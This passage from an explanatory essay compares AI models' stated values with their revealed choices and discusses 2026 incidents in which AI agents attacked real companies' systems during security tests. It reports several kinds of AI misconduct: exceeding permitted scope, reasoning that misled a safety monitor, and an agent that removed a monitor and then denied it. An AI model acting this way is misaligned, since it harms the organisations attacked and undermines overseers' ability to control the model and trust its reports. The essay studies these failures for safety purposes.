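| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two rankings | −0.115 | −0.318 |
| Consistency of stated values | 0.629 | 0.550 |
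| Consistency of chosen values | 0.692 | 0.762 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. Over a short list of values, correlations this weak suggest that the models' stated rankings were largely unrelated to their choices, rather than the reverse of them. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in their choices.

The chosen values were also more consistent, although the comparison is not exact because the researchers checked stated values across five wordings of the question and chosen values across five kinds of situation. The gap may also depend on how researchers ask, which *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines.

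A designer who wants to know how a model will behave should do more than ask it. But in these experiments even the "revealed" choices were answers to written scenarios and had no consequences. They are similar evidence to drivers saying they would swerve around an animal. It is more useful to watch what a system does during a long task with a goal and obstacles.

### AI agents that entered real systems

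Evidence of that kind appeared in 2026, when AI agents entered real organizations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI reported that several of its models broke out of a test environment. Anthropic added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, the instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online.

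Nobody needs a survey to decide that an AI system shouldn't break into a stranger's computer to finish an exercise. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and that the model couldn't complete within its permitted scope, and settling every trolley problem would not have better prepared a designer for that situation.

The case also shows why designers shouldn't rely on a system's statements about what it believes. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Researchers later reran Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, from various points in the incident. When they made it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence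 was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

One of Anthropic's automated monitors was misled in the same way. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, but about 50% when given only the actions and their results.

Similar harm can have different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented that incident, but they would probably have done less to stop Mythos 5.

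Estimating how often this happens is as hard as estimating how often a swerve kills somebody. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs in which a model had attacked real systems, or about one per 69 million. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the same model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Neither figure measures the risk in ordinary use. Most of the transcripts never put a model in a comparable situation, while the simulation was designed to provoke bad behavior, and a model could correctly conclude that it was in a simulation. Estimating the risk would require knowing how often a model in deployment meets an impossible task with unclear permission, which Anthropic doesn't know.

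The configuration mistake can't be the whole explanation either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In that test, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model also took unauthorized actions there.

### Objections to learning from records

Records describe past systems, and AI models change much faster than human drivers do, so a developer has to test each version. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Nobody could have predicted this from the results of seven other Claude models, whose rates were between 12% and 39%. The rate for Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was 33%.

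But developers can rerun the same moment many times, while crash investigators can't replay a fatal crash or change its conditions. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When researchers reran the model, it continued the attack in most cases, so the original record is less reassuring than it looks on its own.

New systems also have little record to learn from. Near misses can help, because they are more common than accidents. In the naturalistic driving study by Sarkar and colleagues, only eight of the 286 emergencies ended in a crash, so an analyst who counted only crashes would have lost 97% of the data. For an AI agent, near misses include harmful actions that a monitor blocked and harmful plans that the agent dropped. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026)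 reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. Such reports help find situations that nobody had tested, but they can't show which company's models are safest, because a company that searches harder will find more incidents. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that its first three cases were isolated and "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison".

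The most serious objection is that the worst harms may have no precedent. By the rule of three, a million runs without a disaster show only that the rate is probably below about one in 333,000, which is far too high if a disaster could kill millions of people. Engineers can try to divide an unprecedented event into steps that have happened before and estimate the probability of each. If a model attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses one attempt in 100, the combined risk is one in 100,000 if the two failures are independent. But in the Mythos 5 incident, the reasoning that accompanied the attack also misled the monitor. If that always happened, the risk would be one in 1,000.

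Surveys can't fill this gap, because researchers can't ask the public about a disaster nobody has imagined. Designers can limit what a system can do until they know more, as Tesla did when it kept its robotaxis off the road at night. How much usefulness to give up for this caution is a value judgment that can't be settled by records.

People's values already shape what they record. The US fatal-crash census, for example, counts the people who die but not the deer. Anthropic's largest search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it couldn't have found every other kind of harm. Gathering facts first is therefore not neutral, and people outside the company should have some say in what it counts. Awad and colleagues propose something similar, called "Society in the Loop". Researchers would measure how machines behave and express the results in terms that citizens can compare with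 their own values, repeating this as the behavior and the values change. The team admits that the process may be "painfully slow".

How often something happens cannot establish what anyone ought to do. This applies to the common shortcut in safety work of treating the human average as the acceptable level. More than 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024, but that doesn't make the number acceptable for machines. Crash records can only narrow down which judgments people still have to make.

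### Rules and judgment in published behavior documents

AI companies publish documents that describe how their language models should behave, much as a specification does for a car. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

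OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A car's designers rely on a planner for the same reason. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm under the new Spec includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action. A model can do this only if it has the facts it needs to predict those consequences.

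The Spec restricts this judgment through a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, but not one its models should pursue autonomously. Otherwise the company would be deciding moral questions for everybody by training models to choose which instructions to obey. The new Spec similarly warns against a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. The model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

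*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts this approach with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In his view, the Spec still consists of principles and rules for action, while the constitution emphasizes character and virtue.

The choice between rules and judgment matters in cases like the 2026 incidents. Suppose breaking into a real company is 10,000 times as bad as failing an exercise. A model that weighed the expected harm correctly would stop whenever it saw more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the target was real. But this calculation is no use if the model's estimate of that chance is biased towards finishing the task. The Spec replaces the estimate with a rule that users can't override. The model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless somebody explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task seems to be a simulation.

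This rule resembles the one that a car should stay still after it may have hit a person, since in both cases the designer has reason to distrust the software's estimate. The AI rule still needs interpretation. The instructions in Anthropic's tests described a simulation without internet access, and a model that persists in its task might treat that description as permission. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since an attack on the intended target is a direct effect.

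Writing the rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Constantin notes that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Each clause therefore needs a test, as in the sample specification for cars.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model or a reader what to do when a case is hard. The Moral Machine had the opposite problem, since its cases were hard only because of the conditions they stipulated. Incident records could supply better examples, such as cases where an agent can't finish its task without exceeding its permissions.

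### Whether preferences are the right target

Much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, treats those values as preferences that a system should learn and satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject this view. They dispute that a system serving one person should simply maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences, or that one serving many people should do so for their combined preferences. They would rather have the people a system affects negotiate standards that suit its social role, and align the system with those standards.

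Driving already has a standard of this kind in the UK's "careful and competent" driver, which isn't an average of what passengers want. A late passenger may want to go faster, but the standard doesn't let the car endanger a cyclist to save time. Still, whoever applies the standard needs both crash data and a view about acceptable risk, and people negotiating it would also have to express preferences. The proposal mainly changes which preferences count, by requiring reasons that other people could accept.

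*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a different problem: preferences form partly through interaction with the system itself. If a developer measures success only by whether users get what they say they want, a system that changes what they want can score as well as one that respects their choices. The self-driving car is an easier case because it has no opportunity to change anyone's preferences in the second before a crash, and the grip of its tyres doesn't depend on what its passengers think. A chatbot that somebody talks to every day for a year may well influence their opinions, so its developer can't take their approval at the end of the year as proof that it behaved well.
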